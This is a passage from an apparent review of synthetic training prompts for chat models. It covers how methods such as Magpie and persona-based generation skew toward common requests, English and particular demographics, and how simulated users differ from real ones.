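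For UltraChat, a model lists broad topics, divides them into subtopics and writes questions under each, so "health" might lead to "sleep" and then to "How does caffeine affect deep sleep?" UltraChat also uses the names of things with Wikipedia entries, which adds prompts about obscure subjects that a small list of seeds would miss. But many requests, such as one for advice about a sister who has stopped speaking to the user since a funeral, don't fit a subject heading or an encyclopedia entry.

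Xu and colleagues introduced Magpie, a method that needs neither seeds nor topics. A chat model reads a conversation as one continuous text, with markers showing where each speaker's turn begins. The researchers gave Llama 3 only the marker that opens a user's turn. The model continued the text with a plausible user message and stopped at the end of the turn. Their example is "What material should I use to build a nest?" The researchers then gave the model each message in the normal way to get a response. Repeating this produced 3 million conversations from the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 in 206 hours of computing on a single graphics processor, and 1 million from the 70-billion-parameter version in 614 hours.

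Meta has not published the data from which Llama 3 learned what users write. Xu and colleagues suggest that models retain an implicit memory of the prompts in their training data, even if training didn't reward them for predicting those prompts. If so, the messages Llama 3 generates for Magpie partly reproduce Meta's private prompt distribution, including any gaps in it.

The last method grounds each prompt in a document. Zhu and colleagues, who call their version attributed grounding, start with real prompts. For each one, a model picks out the key concepts, a Google search finds a relevant page, and the model invents a user and a motive that would explain the prompt. These worked examples then guide a smaller model, which takes a new web page, invents someone who might be reading it and why, and writes what that person would ask. The final dataset, SynthQuestions, has a million prompts.

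One sample starts from a scientific abstract about testing thyroid nodules. According to the abstract, more than 20% of people have a nodule that a doctor can feel, and 95% of nodules are benign. The model's invented user is a medical researcher who asks how to design a diagnostic tool using "multiplex PCR", a laboratory technique for detecting several mutations at once. A reader of the abstract might reasonably ask this, but far more people have found a lump in their neck and want to know if it is cancer, and they probably haven't read the abstract. Grounding prompts in documents adds new subjects, but it also favours people who read and write such documents.

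Current recipes combine these methods and add others, including personas, which are descriptions of invented people. Many newer prompts start from something the model will have to use. For Olmo 3, models received descriptions of software tools and wrote whole sessions around them, including the user's requests. This produced about 200,000 examples. Some of Nemotron 3 Ultra's search questions come from Wikidata, a database of linked facts. Software starts from a "well-connected" entry, follows four to eight links at random, and turns the facts along the way into a question. These questions are hard and have checkable answers, but they are less likely to start from an entry with few links, such as a village or a minor local official.

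### How rare requests get lost

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, and developers can adjust how strongly sampling favours the likely ones. The setting is called temperature. If the shares of different kinds of request behaved like word probabilities, sampling at temperature $T$ would change a share $p_i$ to

$$q_i=\frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

A temperature of 1 leaves the distribution unchanged. Temperatures below 1 shift probability from rare kinds of request to common ones. The table applies the formula to four invented kinds that start at 50%, 30%, 19% and 1%.

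| Temperature | 50% kind | 30% kind | 19% kind | 1% kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 46.1% | 30.6% | 21.3% | 2.0% |
| 1 | 50% | 30% | 19% | 1% |
| 0.8 | 54.5% | 28.8% | 16.3% | 0.41% |
| 0.5 | 66.5% | 23.9% | 9.6% | 0.03% |

In a set of 10,000 prompts, the rare kind would fall from 100 prompts to about 41 at a temperature of 0.8 and about 3 at 0.5. The most common kind would grow by only 9% at 0.8, so a developer looking at the main categories might not notice anything wrong.

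Top-p sampling, which excludes unlikely words, can have a stronger effect. With a cut-off of 99%, it keeps the most likely options until their probabilities add up to 99% and drops the rest. The first three kinds in the example add up to exactly 99%, so the fourth would disappear. Real sampling works word by word, so the loss for a whole category will differ from these figures, but many small biases toward typical words can still add up to a strong bias toward typical requests.

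Developers can instead choose sampling settings that increase variety. Xu and colleagues used temperatures from 1 to 1.25 and cut-offs of 99% or higher. Raising either setting made the prompts much more varied and slightly reduced their average quality. But a high temperature can't restore a kind of request to which the model gives almost no probability, and training may already have concentrated the model's probability on fewer kinds of request.

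Deduplication, which removes near-copies, protects unusual requests but erases the evidence of how many people share a need. When preparing their real prompts, Zhu and colleagues used software to group prompts with very similar meanings and kept one from each group. They also kept every prompt that resembled no other. If 5,000 people asked in almost the same words how to appeal against a refused visa, only one of those requests would remain, and it would count as much as a single person's question about tuning a lute.

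Filters for difficulty remove much more. Zhu and colleagues began with 1.92 million conversations and cut them to 690,000 by removing incomplete and non-English conversations, likely test questions and duplicates. A model then gave each prompt a point for each of seven criteria it met, including specificity and technical accuracy. Only the 29,000 prompts with full marks became seeds, or 1.5% of the starting pool. A request to make a letter to a landlord sound less angry would probably have been dropped because it would not earn the point for technical accuracy. The researchers describe the pool's seven sources as human-labelled, but one of them is UltraChat, which they class elsewhere as synthetic.

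Quality filters often measure how well a prompt is written. Xu and colleagues had a model rate prompts for clarity, specificity and coherence, and some of their ready-made filters keep only prompts rated "good" or better. In most of those filters, the last step keeps only the conversations with the longest responses, typically 300,000. A question that needs a one-line answer will probably be removed at that step, even if many people ask it.

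Djuhera and colleagues offer a reason to keep some badly written prompts. They had a model label two large open training sets, and it rated about 10% of the prompts "poor" or "very poor" because they were unclear or lacked context. In single exchanges, worse prompts tended to get worse responses. In longer conversations, the response was often good anyway, because later messages cleared up the confusion. A model can learn from such conversations how to handle a vague request. Even so, their first recipe kept only prompts rated "excellent".

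Some filters affect particular languages. Ettinger and colleagues discard examples with an excessive number of Chinese characters or with Chinese political values in the reasoning, probably to remove text from the Chinese models that wrote many of the responses. But 13% of WildChat is in Chinese, so the filter may also have reduced the weight of people who wrote in Chinese. For its translated safety data, NVIDIA had each example translated back into English and removed those that no longer closely matched the original, about 10–15% in each language. This removes bad translations, but it probably also removes a disproportionate share of the idioms and local expressions that are hardest to translate.

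### Synthetic prompts beside human ones

The next table compares the tasks in human and synthetic prompts. Djuhera and colleagues labelled two datasets, Tülu 3 and SmolTalk. Tülu 3 combines real user requests with existing specialist datasets and prompts from GPT-4o. SmolTalk relies mainly on generated prompts, many made with Magpie.

| Prompts | Written by | Main tasks |
|---|---|---|
| WildChat, English opening prompts | People | Writing 62%, analysis 14%, code under 7% |
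| ChatGPT, consumer messages | People | Practical guidance, information and writing nearly 80%, code 4% |
| Magpie, from Llama 3 70B | A model | Information seeking over 50%, then creative writing, advice, planning and maths |
| Tülu 3 | Both | Maths 36%, information seeking 25%, code 15% |
| SmolTalk | Mostly models | Editing, creative writing, brainstorming and advice about 30%, maths 23%, code 13% |

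The categories come from different classifiers, so small differences mean little. The high shares of maths and code in the last two rows reflect developers' choices. Magpie gives a better idea of what a model writes when nobody specifies a subject, and it contains many more requests for information than WildChat. That could put it closer to ordinary ChatGPT use, where people ask for information or advice more often than for a piece of writing. Xu and colleagues say that Magpie's mix matches what human users ask for, but they support this by citing AlpacaEval, a benchmark for comparing models.

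The mix of languages differs more clearly. English accounts for 95% of Tülu 3 and 99% of SmolTalk, compared with 53% of WildChat, and more than half of ChatGPT's active users mainly use another language. Developers can correct this. About 46,000 of the examples in *Apertus*, or 1.1%, are in Romansh, a Swiss language with about 60,000 speakers. They make up less than 0.001% of the world's population, which gives a coverage ratio of over a thousand. The examples are dictionary entries, sentences to translate and exercises in telling the language's varieties apart. They should help a model learn Romansh, but they contain little information about what its speakers want from a chatbot.

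The best figures on length and style come from systems that look up documents before answering, where people's messages resemble web searches. *The Coverage Illusion* (2026) compares 1,000 real queries sent to a Danish system with three synthetic sets of the same size.

| Queries | Average words | One word | Two or three words | Four to seven words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real users | 7.0 | 8.8% | 18.5% | 42.2% |
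| Synthetic, keywords | 6.5 | 0.2% | 10.9% | 57.9% |
| Synthetic, conversational | 14.4 | 0.0% | 0.6% | 8.5% |
| Synthetic, chatty | 21.5 | 0.0% | 0.2% | 4.3% |

The keyword set matched the average length of real queries but not the range of lengths. Of the real queries, 27% had three words or fewer, compared with 11% of the keyword set. The researchers produced the conversational set by asking a model for natural questions of the sort "someone would ask a person". The model produced well-formed questions, but only 21% of the real queries were well-formed sentences.

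*Towards Understanding Bias in Synthetic Data for Evaluation* (2025) also found that human queries tended to be shorter, in a smaller comparison of 51 human queries and 31 synthetic ones. The student questions in *Beyond Benchmark Scores* are also short, such as "Timetable?", while one generated question was what administrative conditions a student must meet to register for the next semester. Nearly half of the students' questions needed live information or had to be turned away. A generator working from existing documents won't produce such questions, because it only writes questions that those documents can answer. A model trained on its output would get little practice at saying it doesn't know.

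In chatbots, human prompts may instead be longer than synthetic ones, because people paste in long documents. Length also varies widely between human sources. *Search Arena* (2025) reports an average prompt length of 594.9 for WildChat and 57.1 for its own collection, whose users were talking to models with web search. A synthetic set that matched one of these averages would differ from the other by a factor of about ten.

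The spread of lengths is more informative than the average. Xu and colleagues report the average length of an exchange, apparently counting prompt and response together, and the standard deviation, which measures how much lengths vary. The standard deviation was 1.13 times the average for WildChat and 1.33 times for LMSYS-Chat-1M, but only 0.47 times for UltraChat and 0.44 times for the Magpie set from Llama 3 70B. Exchanges in these two synthetic sets were therefore more uniform in length, but when the researchers applied Magpie to Microsoft's Phi-3, the ratio was 1.06.

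Spelling, register (how formal the writing is) and code-switching (mixing languages within a message) are harder to compare because there are few measurements. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) proposes a set of checks on real and simulated users' messages, including reading level, vocabulary variety and the number of grammatical mistakes. It argues that errors matter because a chatbot has to recover from the misunderstandings they cause. None of those checks would detect code-switching directly, and a grammar checker built for one language might count it as a mistake. Synthetic prompts may contain little code-switching because developers usually ask for one language at a time, and a filter that keeps only English may drop a message that is half in Hindi.

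### Magpie's claim to broad coverage

Magpie has the strongest claim to cover what people ask, because it is not limited by anyone's list of tasks. To support this claim, Xu and colleagues took 10,000 prompts from each of four datasets, converted each prompt into numbers representing its meaning, and used a technique called t-SNE to plot them on a flat map, with similar prompts close together. Magpie's points covered the whole area occupied by the other three datasets, which the researchers took as a sign that it covered a broader range of topics.

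The plot compares Magpie with Alpaca, Evol-Instruct and UltraChat, which are all synthetic. Magpie may well be broader than its predecessors, but without human prompts the plot can't show whether it covers what people ask. The researchers could have included some, since they used WildChat and ShareGPT elsewhere in the paper to compare trained models. Zhu and colleagues make a similar claim for SynthQuestions, and their plot also compares it only with synthetic sets.

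Adding WildChat to the plot would only partly solve the problem. Area on a t-SNE map has no fixed meaning, because the technique keeps neighbouring prompts together but distorts larger distances. Area is also a poor measure of frequency, since one question about a refused visa can extend it as much as a thousand such questions.

*Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026), however, found that users picked at random from WildChat were not necessarily more varied than the invented users in recent synthetic datasets. It compared users by the personal attributes that could be extracted from their conversations. Many WildChat users talked only about coding, and many others had used the chatbot too little to reveal much about themselves.

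A synthetic dataset can be more diverse than a human one without being more representative, because giving equal space to every kind of request overrepresents the rare ones. The same study points out that real logs are large enough for a developer to select a more varied subset, which would also overrepresent rare requests.

### Generating from generated prompts

The losses can build up if one model's prompts train the next model, which then writes new prompts. In the earlier example, the rare kind of request fell from 1% to 0.41% after one round at a temperature of 0.8. If each new model learned the previous round's shares exactly and sampled the same way, a second round would reduce it to 0.13% and a third to 0.03%.

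Rare requests can also vanish by chance, without any sharpening. If one prompt in a thousand comes from a small group and a developer samples 1,000 prompts, there is a 37% chance that none come from that group. Apart from pretraining, a model trained only on that sample would have no way to learn that such requests exist.

Researchers call the general problem model collapse. *Context Collapse* (2026), a survey of the research, describes two stages. A model first loses the rare cases, and later its output converges on a narrow range that no longer resembles the original data. The first stage matters more here because a model can score well on common tasks while the rare ones disappear.

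*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes keeping some human data in every round as the standard remedy. If a fifth of the prompts in each round are a random sample from the original log, a kind of request that made up 1% of the log will make up at least 0.2% of each round on average, even if the generator never produces any.

How much is enough depends on what a developer is trying to prevent. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) proves, for a simplified case in which the data follow a bell-shaped distribution, that collapse is inevitable if synthetic data completely replace real data in each generation. Keeping even 1% real data changes the picture. The theorem gives the minimum expected distance between the original distribution and the one that remains after $T$ generations (here $T$ is not temperature):

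$$1-\exp\!\left(-\frac{T^2 d_{\text{eff}}}{128\,\pi\, n_{\min}}\right)$$

The distance runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for completely different ones. $d_{\text{eff}}$ is roughly the number of independent ways the data vary, and $n_{\min}$ is the smallest sample in any generation. With $d_{\text{eff}} = 100$ and $n_{\min} = 10{,}000$, the guaranteed distance is only about 0.002 after ten generations and 0.22 after a hundred. The real damage may happen much faster, but the theorem establishes only that collapse happens eventually.

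Other results sound much more alarming. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) warns that even a small proportion of synthetic data can cause collapse, and that the share of real data must stay high enough. *Context Collapse* cites a proof that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its training set grows. This is compatible with the finding about 1% real data because the two results measure different things. Mixing in a little real data may keep errors from growing without limit, but a model trained on even a small amount of synthetic data may still be worse than one trained on none.

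Most of this research concerns training data in general, and it is uncertain how well it applies to prompts. Developers don't usually feed one generation's prompts straight into the next. They bring in new documents, tools and problems, which work against collapse even if no user wrote them. But Self-Instruct does use its own output as examples for later rounds. A model trained on Magpie prompts learns from user queries that Llama 3 generated, and applying Magpie to that model would produce prompts modeled on those synthetic queries.

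*Agentic Large Language Models* cites evidence that relying on only a few sources of synthetic data makes a model more fragile, which is a reason to use several generators. But different models may have similar habits. Feuer and Hegde (2025), in *WILDCHAT-50M*, had more than 50 open models respond to the prompts in WildChat and found the responses unusually similar to one another. They also found no benefit from training on a mix of responses from several models. Both findings are about responses, and models might vary more when they write prompts, but a developer should check this before counting ten generators as ten independent points of view.

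Human data can also preserve only the kinds of requests it contains. If a fifth of each round's prompts came from WildChat, where Spanish makes up less than 3%, the guaranteed minimum share for Spanish would be below 0.6%. If that fifth came from the 29,000 difficult English prompts that Zhu and colleagues selected, Spanish would have no guaranteed share at all.

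## Invented personas and simulated users as stand-ins for people

If a prompt set contains few requests from older Brazilian women, a developer can ask a model to write some. Developers usually invent a persona first. The developer picks a few attributes, such as an age, an occupation and a city, and has a model expand them into a short biography. In a second instruction, the developer gives the model the biography and asks for a prompt this person might send.

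Suppose a developer gives a model the attributes "67, female, retired school cook, Recife". The model might add that she sings in a church choir and dotes on her grandchildren, and then write, "Can you suggest a traditional dessert for our parish festival?" The choir, the grandchildren and the festival all came from its associations with those attributes.

How much the model makes up depends on where the persona comes from. In the simplest version, the model invents the whole person. More careful developers draw attributes such as age, sex and region from census tables, so that the personas match the population on at least those attributes, and let the model fill in the rest. Others start from text written by real people, such as social media posts, and have a model summarise each author.

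Researchers often don't say whom their personas should represent. *Whose Personae?* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 63 peer-reviewed studies that used personas with language models. Of these, 43% targeted an undifferentiated "general population", and only 35% discussed whether the personas were representative. Gender appeared in 25 studies, but language and disability in only five each. Most of the studies used personas to personalise or test models rather than to write training prompts, but developers who generate prompts have the same need to define a target population.

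### Who a model invents when nobody specifies

Li, Zhong and Kamalloo (2026), in *Behaviorally Grounded User Profiles from the Wild*, compared freely invented people with real ones. They showed a model a few example profiles and asked it for a fake one, over and over with different random seeds. They also built 826 profiles from posts on Bluesky, a social network, and used the participants in PRISM, the survey that recruited for diversity, as a benchmark. For each set they measured how widely attributes such as birth country were spread, using entropy:

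$$H=-\sum_i p_i\log_2 p_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the share of people in category $i$. Entropy is zero if everyone belongs to the same category and rises as people spread out across categories. For birth country it was 0.922 for the invented profiles, 3.605 for the Bluesky profiles and 4.328 for PRISM. To make these figures easier to read, the table converts them to $2^H$, the number of equally common categories that would give the same entropy. The conversion assumes the published entropies use base-2 logarithms.

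| Attribute | Freely invented | From Bluesky posts | PRISM participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birth country | 1.9 | 12.2 | 20.1 |
| Age group | 1.6 | 4.4 | 5.5 |
| Employment | 1.2 | 3.7 | 4.9 |
| Religion | 1.3 | 2.0 | 2.9 |
| Ethnicity | 2.9 | 2.9 | 3.5 |

The invented people were as varied in ethnicity as the Bluesky profiles, but their birthplaces were only about as varied as those of a population split between two countries. A developer who checked only ethnicity would have missed the collapse in birthplace diversity.

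The researchers deliberately kept the instruction plain, and a more elaborate one would probably have produced more variety. Higher entropy isn't always better, because a set that gave Iceland as much weight as India would score very well despite India's far larger population.

*Privasis* (Kim, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) shows a less predictable distortion. It contains 1.4 million synthetic documents, such as medical notes and tax records, about invented people. The researchers started with first names from a US Social Security database and had models fill in details such as surname, ethnicity and citizenship. Yet 95% of the resulting people were not American. The most common ethnicity was South Asian, followed by European and Black. The researchers report that East Asian, Latin American, Hispanic and Mestizo people were particularly under-represented relative to the real world.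 They also drew ages at random with equal probability, which doesn't match a real population.

This was hard to see in individual documents. In a blind review, readers judged 113 of 128 *Privasis* records natural and coherent, compared with 111 of 128 documents written by people. *Privasis* contains documents rather than prompts, but a developer reading a sample of prompts could miss the same kind of problem, because each prompt might look plausible even if none came from a Mexican persona.

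### Bias that grows with detail

Drawing personas from a census should prevent these problems, at least for the attributes that the census records. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch*, tested what happens when a model then adds the rest. They sampled 1,000 people for each US state, using census data on which combinations of age, sex and race occur there. No language model had any part in this step. They then had models add detail to these people in three increasing amounts:

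- income, education, occupation and industry, using the Census Bureau's own categories
- open-ended attributes as well, such as political affiliation and leisure interests
- a free-form biography, with no template

The researchers used six open models to generate about a million personas. They then had a model answer survey questions as each persona would.

In one test, Llama 3.1 70B wrote the personas and simulated their votes in the 2024 US presidential election. The personas with only census data came closest to the real result. As the model added detail, the simulated vote shifted left, and with free-form biographies the Democrats won every state. The same shift appeared for the 2016 and 2020 elections, whose results were presumably in the model's training data, and it persisted when one model wrote the personas and another simulated the votes.

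Every version started from the same ages, sexes, races and states, so all of them would have passed a check on those four attributes. The bias came from the details that nobody had sampled.

Personas with more model-written detail also differed on non-political questions. They were more likely to choose an expensive green car over a cheaper, dirtier one, liberal arts over science and engineering, and *La La Land* over *Transformers*. The researchers had no answers from real people to compare these with, so the results show only the direction of the change. The biographies also became more positive in tone.

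The study measured opinions, so how the same biographies would affect prompts is less certain. But people who differ in their politics, cars and films probably also differ in what they ask a chatbot. A developer could create the correct number of rural Texan personas and still have too many of them ask for help choosing an electric car.

Personality descriptions can distort the population even more. In *The Personality Trap*, Amidei, Ferreira and colleagues (2026) gave five models 826 completed personality questionnaires and asked for a person to match each one. The answers had been simulated for a group of young people, 79% of them women. The models were given only the 24 yes-or-no answers from each questionnaire and had to make up the person's age, sex, race, religion and other details.

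The personas' demographics depended heavily on the model. Given the same questionnaires, GPT-3.5 generated personas that were 91% women, while Llama 3.2 3B generated no women. GPT-4o's personas were 99% white. None of the five models generated any Muslim or Jewish personas. A developer who switched to a cheaper model could therefore change the sex ratio of the personas without changing the instructions.

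The researchers then altered the answers to give the maximum score for Psychoticism, a trait that the questionnaire's developers associate with aggression and antisocial behaviour. The share of non-binary people rose from 29% to 89% for GPT-4o and from 3% to 97% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Amidei and colleagues know of no research linking the trait to being non-binary, and they warn that the models may be treating non-binary identities as pathological. All five models date from 2024 or earlier, so newer ones may behave differently.

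This result also shows a weakness of counting. If a developer used these personas to write prompts, non-binary people would have a coverage ratio far above 1, but the prompts counted as theirs would come from characters built to be hostile.

### What real posts add

To build their Bluesky profiles, Li, Zhong and Kamalloo had a model read up to 100 posts by each user and note what each post suggested about its author. For example, a post about taking 5,252 photos in one night suggested that its author loved photography. The model then removed duplicates and contradictions and summarised the rest. One profile describes someone who handles property sales in Sydney, runs an Indian catering business and is interested in airports and maritime history. A model given only "Australian, self-employed" would be unlikely to invent that combination.

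The profiles were mostly faithful to the posts. The researchers split 50 profiles into 1,288 claims, and another model judged that the users' posts supported 88.2% of them. A smaller check by people gave a similar figure.

To test whether the profiles were useful, the researchers had a large model predict what each person would like or how it should answer that person's questions, then trained five smaller models on the results. The models trained with Bluesky profiles beat those trained with freely invented ones in 13 of 15 comparisons on recommending films, books and news. They also scored higher on average at answering open-ended questions, by 0.04 to 1.24 points out of 10.

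Real posts didn't help in two other tests. One tested whether a model could predict which response a PRISM participant would prefer. PRISM describes its participants by categories such as age and birthplace, so the researchers reduced the Bluesky profiles to the same categories. After that, the real and invented profiles led to the same predicted preference in 87.2% of the training examples, and the models trained on them performed about equally well. The real profiles had apparently been useful mostly because of details that the categories left out.

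The other test was music recommendation on data from Last.fm, where training with either kind of profile made all five models worse than no training. People on Bluesky don't necessarily post about music, and about 31% of their profiles contained no musical terms, while only 8% named an artist or a track. Among the tracks that real listeners liked, 56.4% were by artists already in their history, compared with 24.2% in the data from Bluesky profiles and none in the data from invented ones. Part of the failure was unrelated to personas, because half of the training examples were tracks that the person liked, while 90% of the test examples were tracks that they didn't.

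The strongest objection to using real posts is that good census-based personas may do almost as well. Li, Zhong and Kamalloo also tried Nemotron-Personas on the film test, using a set of synthetic people that NVIDIA matched to US population statistics.

| Persona source | Olmo 3 7B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|
| Freely invented | 0.295 | 0.408 |
| Nemotron-Personas | 0.428 | 0.452 |
| Bluesky profiles | 0.437 | 0.456 |

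The scores are F1, which combines the share of a model's positive predictions that were right with the share of liked films it found. For both models, the Bluesky profiles improved scores over freely invented personas, and NVIDIA's personas achieved more than 90% of that improvement. This is only one test with two small models, but it suggests a developer can get much of the benefit without using anyone's posts.

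None of the synthetic data closely resembled the real data. The researchers compared the two using MAUVE, which scores the similarity of two collections of text from 0 to 1, where 1 means the method can't distinguish them. For news recommendations, the score was 0.013 with invented profiles and 0.090 with Bluesky profiles. In the other areas, it was about 0.01 or less with both.

The study also used the personas for preferences and tailored answers, not for writing prompts. Public posts may be a worse guide to what someone would ask in private than to their preferences. Someone who posts about film photography every day may use a chatbot mainly for questions about a parent's dementia. The researchers also acknowledge that Bluesky's users are a particular group.

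### The right label on an unrealistic request

Even if a persona's attributes are all correct, the prompt written for it can have an unrealistic topic, underlying need or wording. A persona easily changes the topic. If a model is told that a user is a Nigerian shopkeeper, it will probably write about stock, suppliers or local food. It is less likely to write a request like that of the Nigerian user in Roy Chowdhury and Garimella's study whose online seller stopped replying, because that need doesn't follow from the person's nationality or job.

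Models can also use persona details where they don't belong. In one of Li, Zhong and Kamalloo's tests, a trained model framed its answer to a question about hazardous incidents around the user's interest in *Barbie* and a Japanese cartoon. A model writing prompts instead of answers could easily do the same and have every persona mention its hobbies.

The best evidence on wording comes from a study of car searches. *Useful Diversity or Hallucinated Variety?* (Ventirozos, Armitage and colleagues, 2026) started with records of what people had searched for on Autotrader, a British car marketplace, including criteria such as make, price and mileage. Six models turned the records into 118,098 written queries under nine kinds of instruction. Each model received the same records under every instruction, so the underlying need stayed fixed. The study therefore isolates how a persona changes the way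 people ask, but it cannot show how a persona changes what they want.

The demographic instruction used real data about a British postcode area, such as age, income and lifestyle, to describe a person. Other instructions specified a personality or the grammatical forms typical of web searches, or suggested adjectives such as "reliable". The researchers measured how much each set of queries differed from 15,304 queries that people had typed on the live site. They also trained a model on each set to turn queries back into search criteria, and tested each model on queries written by human annotators.

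| Instruction | Distance from live queries (lower is closer) | Accuracy of trained model (F1, out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 902 | 76.0 |
| Demographic persona | 894 | 79.2 |
| Personality | 927 | 78.0 |
| Search-style grammar | 842 | 76.9 |
| Personality, adjectives and search-style grammar | 813 | 79.6 |

Describing how people type reduced the distance to live queries far more than describing who they were. Search-style grammar reduced it by 61 points, and the demographic persona reduced it by 8. The demographic persona ranked fifth of the nine instructions for closeness to live queries, behind all four that specified grammar. A personality description on its own made the queries longer, more often in the first person, and less like the live ones.

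Real searches averaged 4.8 words, and 47.3% had one or two words, such as "BMW 330i". The synthetic queries averaged 17.6 words, and only 0.9% were that short.

Greater diversity also made the queries somewhat less accurate. In one case the criteria mentioned neither a location nor a price, but Gemini 3.1 Pro took both from the persona and wrote "cheapest Volvo XC40 SUV 2018 or newer within 30 miles of Doncaster". Search-style grammar led to a different error, often dropping words such as "under" and "from", which show whether a number is a maximum or a minimum.

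To see how common such errors were among the hardest cases, the researchers had three other models judge 927 synthetic queries that none of their trained models had interpreted correctly. The judges found that 37% misrepresented the original criteria. The share was 28% for queries written with a personality alone and 42% for those that combined personality, adjectives and grammar. One of the researchers checked 100 cases by hand and agreed with 83% of the judgements, but thought the judges flagged too many. The error rate for all queries is probably much lower, since these were only the hard cases.

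Every persona instruction still produced a more accurate model than the plain one did. Varied queries can therefore be useful training data without being realistic. But the test queries came from nine annotators and averaged 14.3 words, much closer in length to the synthetic queries than to live ones. Ventirozos and colleagues never tested the models' accuracy on live searches, so the improvement may not extend to people who type two words. The persona instructions were also longer than the plain one, and the researchers note that this may account for some of the benefit.

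### Simulated users who are too easy to serve

A simulated user is a model that plays the user's side of a conversation. It has to react to what the other model does, whereas a persona that writes one prompt only has to produce a single plausible message. Developers use simulated users to train and test agents (models that carry out tasks with tools) because holding thousands of conversations with people would be slow and expensive.

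Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, compared human and simulated users on τ-bench, a standard test in which an agent handles customer requests for an airline and a retailer. They recruited 451 adults to play the customers in 165 tasks and had 31 models play the same customers. Both groups interacted with the same agent, which ran on GPT-5.2.

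| Customer's messages | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Polite | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Short | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Expressing uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Changing strategy | 8.4% | 19.1% |

When things went wrong, people complained ("This is ridiculous"), while the models tended to offer something else to try, such as a different email address. The models also gave details earlier. A typical person asked for help with a return and gave a first name, while a simulated customer might give a full name, email address, order number and date all at once.

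The agent completed 63.6% of the tasks with people. Its success rate was higher with most of the general-purpose simulators, reaching 77.8% with one of them. It failed about two fifths less often with that simulator than with people.

The study tested a finished agent rather than training one, but an agent trained with such customers would get little practice with someone who writes "wrong size" and expects it to work out the rest. If the simulator also rated its work, the agent might learn from inflated praise. GPT-5.1 rated the agent as more human than people did, by 55% of the scale.

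An obvious fix is to tell the simulator to behave more like a person. Zhou and colleagues gave GPT-5 mini a persona based on their own findings and ran it on 50 tasks. Some of its habits became more human, but its overall likeness to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100. The overall score is the average of six, covering four kinds of behaviour, the agent's success rate and the ratings. For a single behaviour, the score compares the simulator's rate $M$ with the human rate $H$:

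$$100\times\frac{2\min(M,H)}{M+H}$$

GPT-4o's politeness, for example, would score 48.

The human customers were an imperfect standard. They were mostly English-speaking Americans from Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and they were acting. Someone who has really lost 400 dollars on a cancelled flight may be much less patient than someone pretending they have, in which case the true gap between simulated and real customers is larger.

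### Behaviours that simulators miss or invent

A simulator can match people's average behaviour and still fail to represent them. If every simulated customer were polite in 15.3% of messages, the simulation would match the real average but leave out customers who are always polite and customers who are rude. Studying who is missing requires comparing the whole distributions of real and simulated behaviour.

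Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*, compared 24 simulators with real users in WildChat. They took 5,000 real conversations about coding and 5,000 about writing, and had a model summarise each user's goals. They then gave each simulator the same goals and had it talk to an assistant. Another model described the users' behaviour in every conversation, real or simulated, including how they made requests, gave background and responded. The researchers used software to group similar descriptions into 500 clusters, then compared the share of real conversations in each cluster, $P(c)$, with the share of simulated ones, $Q(c)$.

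They measured missing behaviour with the forward Kullback–Leibler divergence:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_c P(c)\log\frac{P(c)}{Q(c)}$$

This divergence grows when people often do something that the simulator rarely does. Swapping $P$ and $Q$ gives the backward divergence, which grows when the simulator often does something that people rarely do. A third measure, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, combines both kinds of error and is zero for identical distributions. The table gives the Jensen–Shannon divergence for a few of the simulators.

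| Compared with real users | Coding | Writing |
|---|---|---|
| Other real users with similar goals | 0.028 | 0.020 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.246 | 0.466 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.248 | 0.479 |
| HumanLM | 0.247 | 0.531 |
| UserLM | 0.349 | 0.411 |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 0.608 | 0.660 |

On coding, even the best simulators were roughly nine times as far from real users as real users were from each other, and on writing they were about 20 times as far. Most of them missed and invented behaviour to about the same extent. For example, GPT-5.4's divergence on coding was 0.261 for missing behaviour and 0.265 for invented behaviour.

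The simulators came fairly close to people in how they made requests and gave background. They were worse at matching people's communication style (including tone, length and politeness) and their mix of conversational moves, such as informing, requesting and confirming. On coding tasks, they tended to leave out some of the moves that real users made. In customer service, Zhou and colleagues report that simulators gave short replies and made accusations less often than people did, and that UserLM sometimes opened by introducing itself as the customer service agent.

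Mehri and colleagues found that a combination of two simulators with different behavior resembled real users more closely than either simulator did alone. The choice of simulators matters because most behaved similarly.

The study probably understates the problem for prompt writing because every simulator received a real person's goal. A model that also has to invent the goals can miss entire kinds of need, and this test wouldn't detect that. The test may also miss rare behaviour. It groups 10,000 real and simulated conversations into 500 clusters, an average of 20 each, so something that two or three people did would probably end up in a larger group.

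### Models trained on real users' messages

UserLM is the best answer to much of this criticism. Most simulators are assistants told to act like users, but they have been trained to be clear, polite and cooperative. UserLM is an 8-billion-parameter model trained instead to write the user's side of WildChat conversations. Its opening prompts were as varied in wording as real ones, measured by the percentage of words that were unique. Naous and colleagues (2025), who introduced the model in *Flipping the Dialogue*, report 94.55% for UserLM, 94.01% for people and 74.42% for GPT-4o.

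In the behaviour study, UserLM also came closer to real users on writing than any of the other 23 simulators did. Mehri and colleagues advise caution about this result, because UserLM was trained on WildChat and the test also used WildChat conversations. But there are other signs that assistant training is part of the problem. In their preliminary experiment on writing, a small Qwen model behaved more like real users before post-training than after.

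UserLM did much worse when playing a customer. On Zhou and colleagues' 100-point scale of overall likeness to people, people scored 92.7 when compared with one another, and the best simulator, the general-purpose model DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. UserLM scored 62.0, and HumanLM, another model trained to simulate people, scored 46.9. UserLM included 4.8 details, such as order numbers, in each message, compared with 2.6 for people, and it sounded certain roughly ten times as often as people did.

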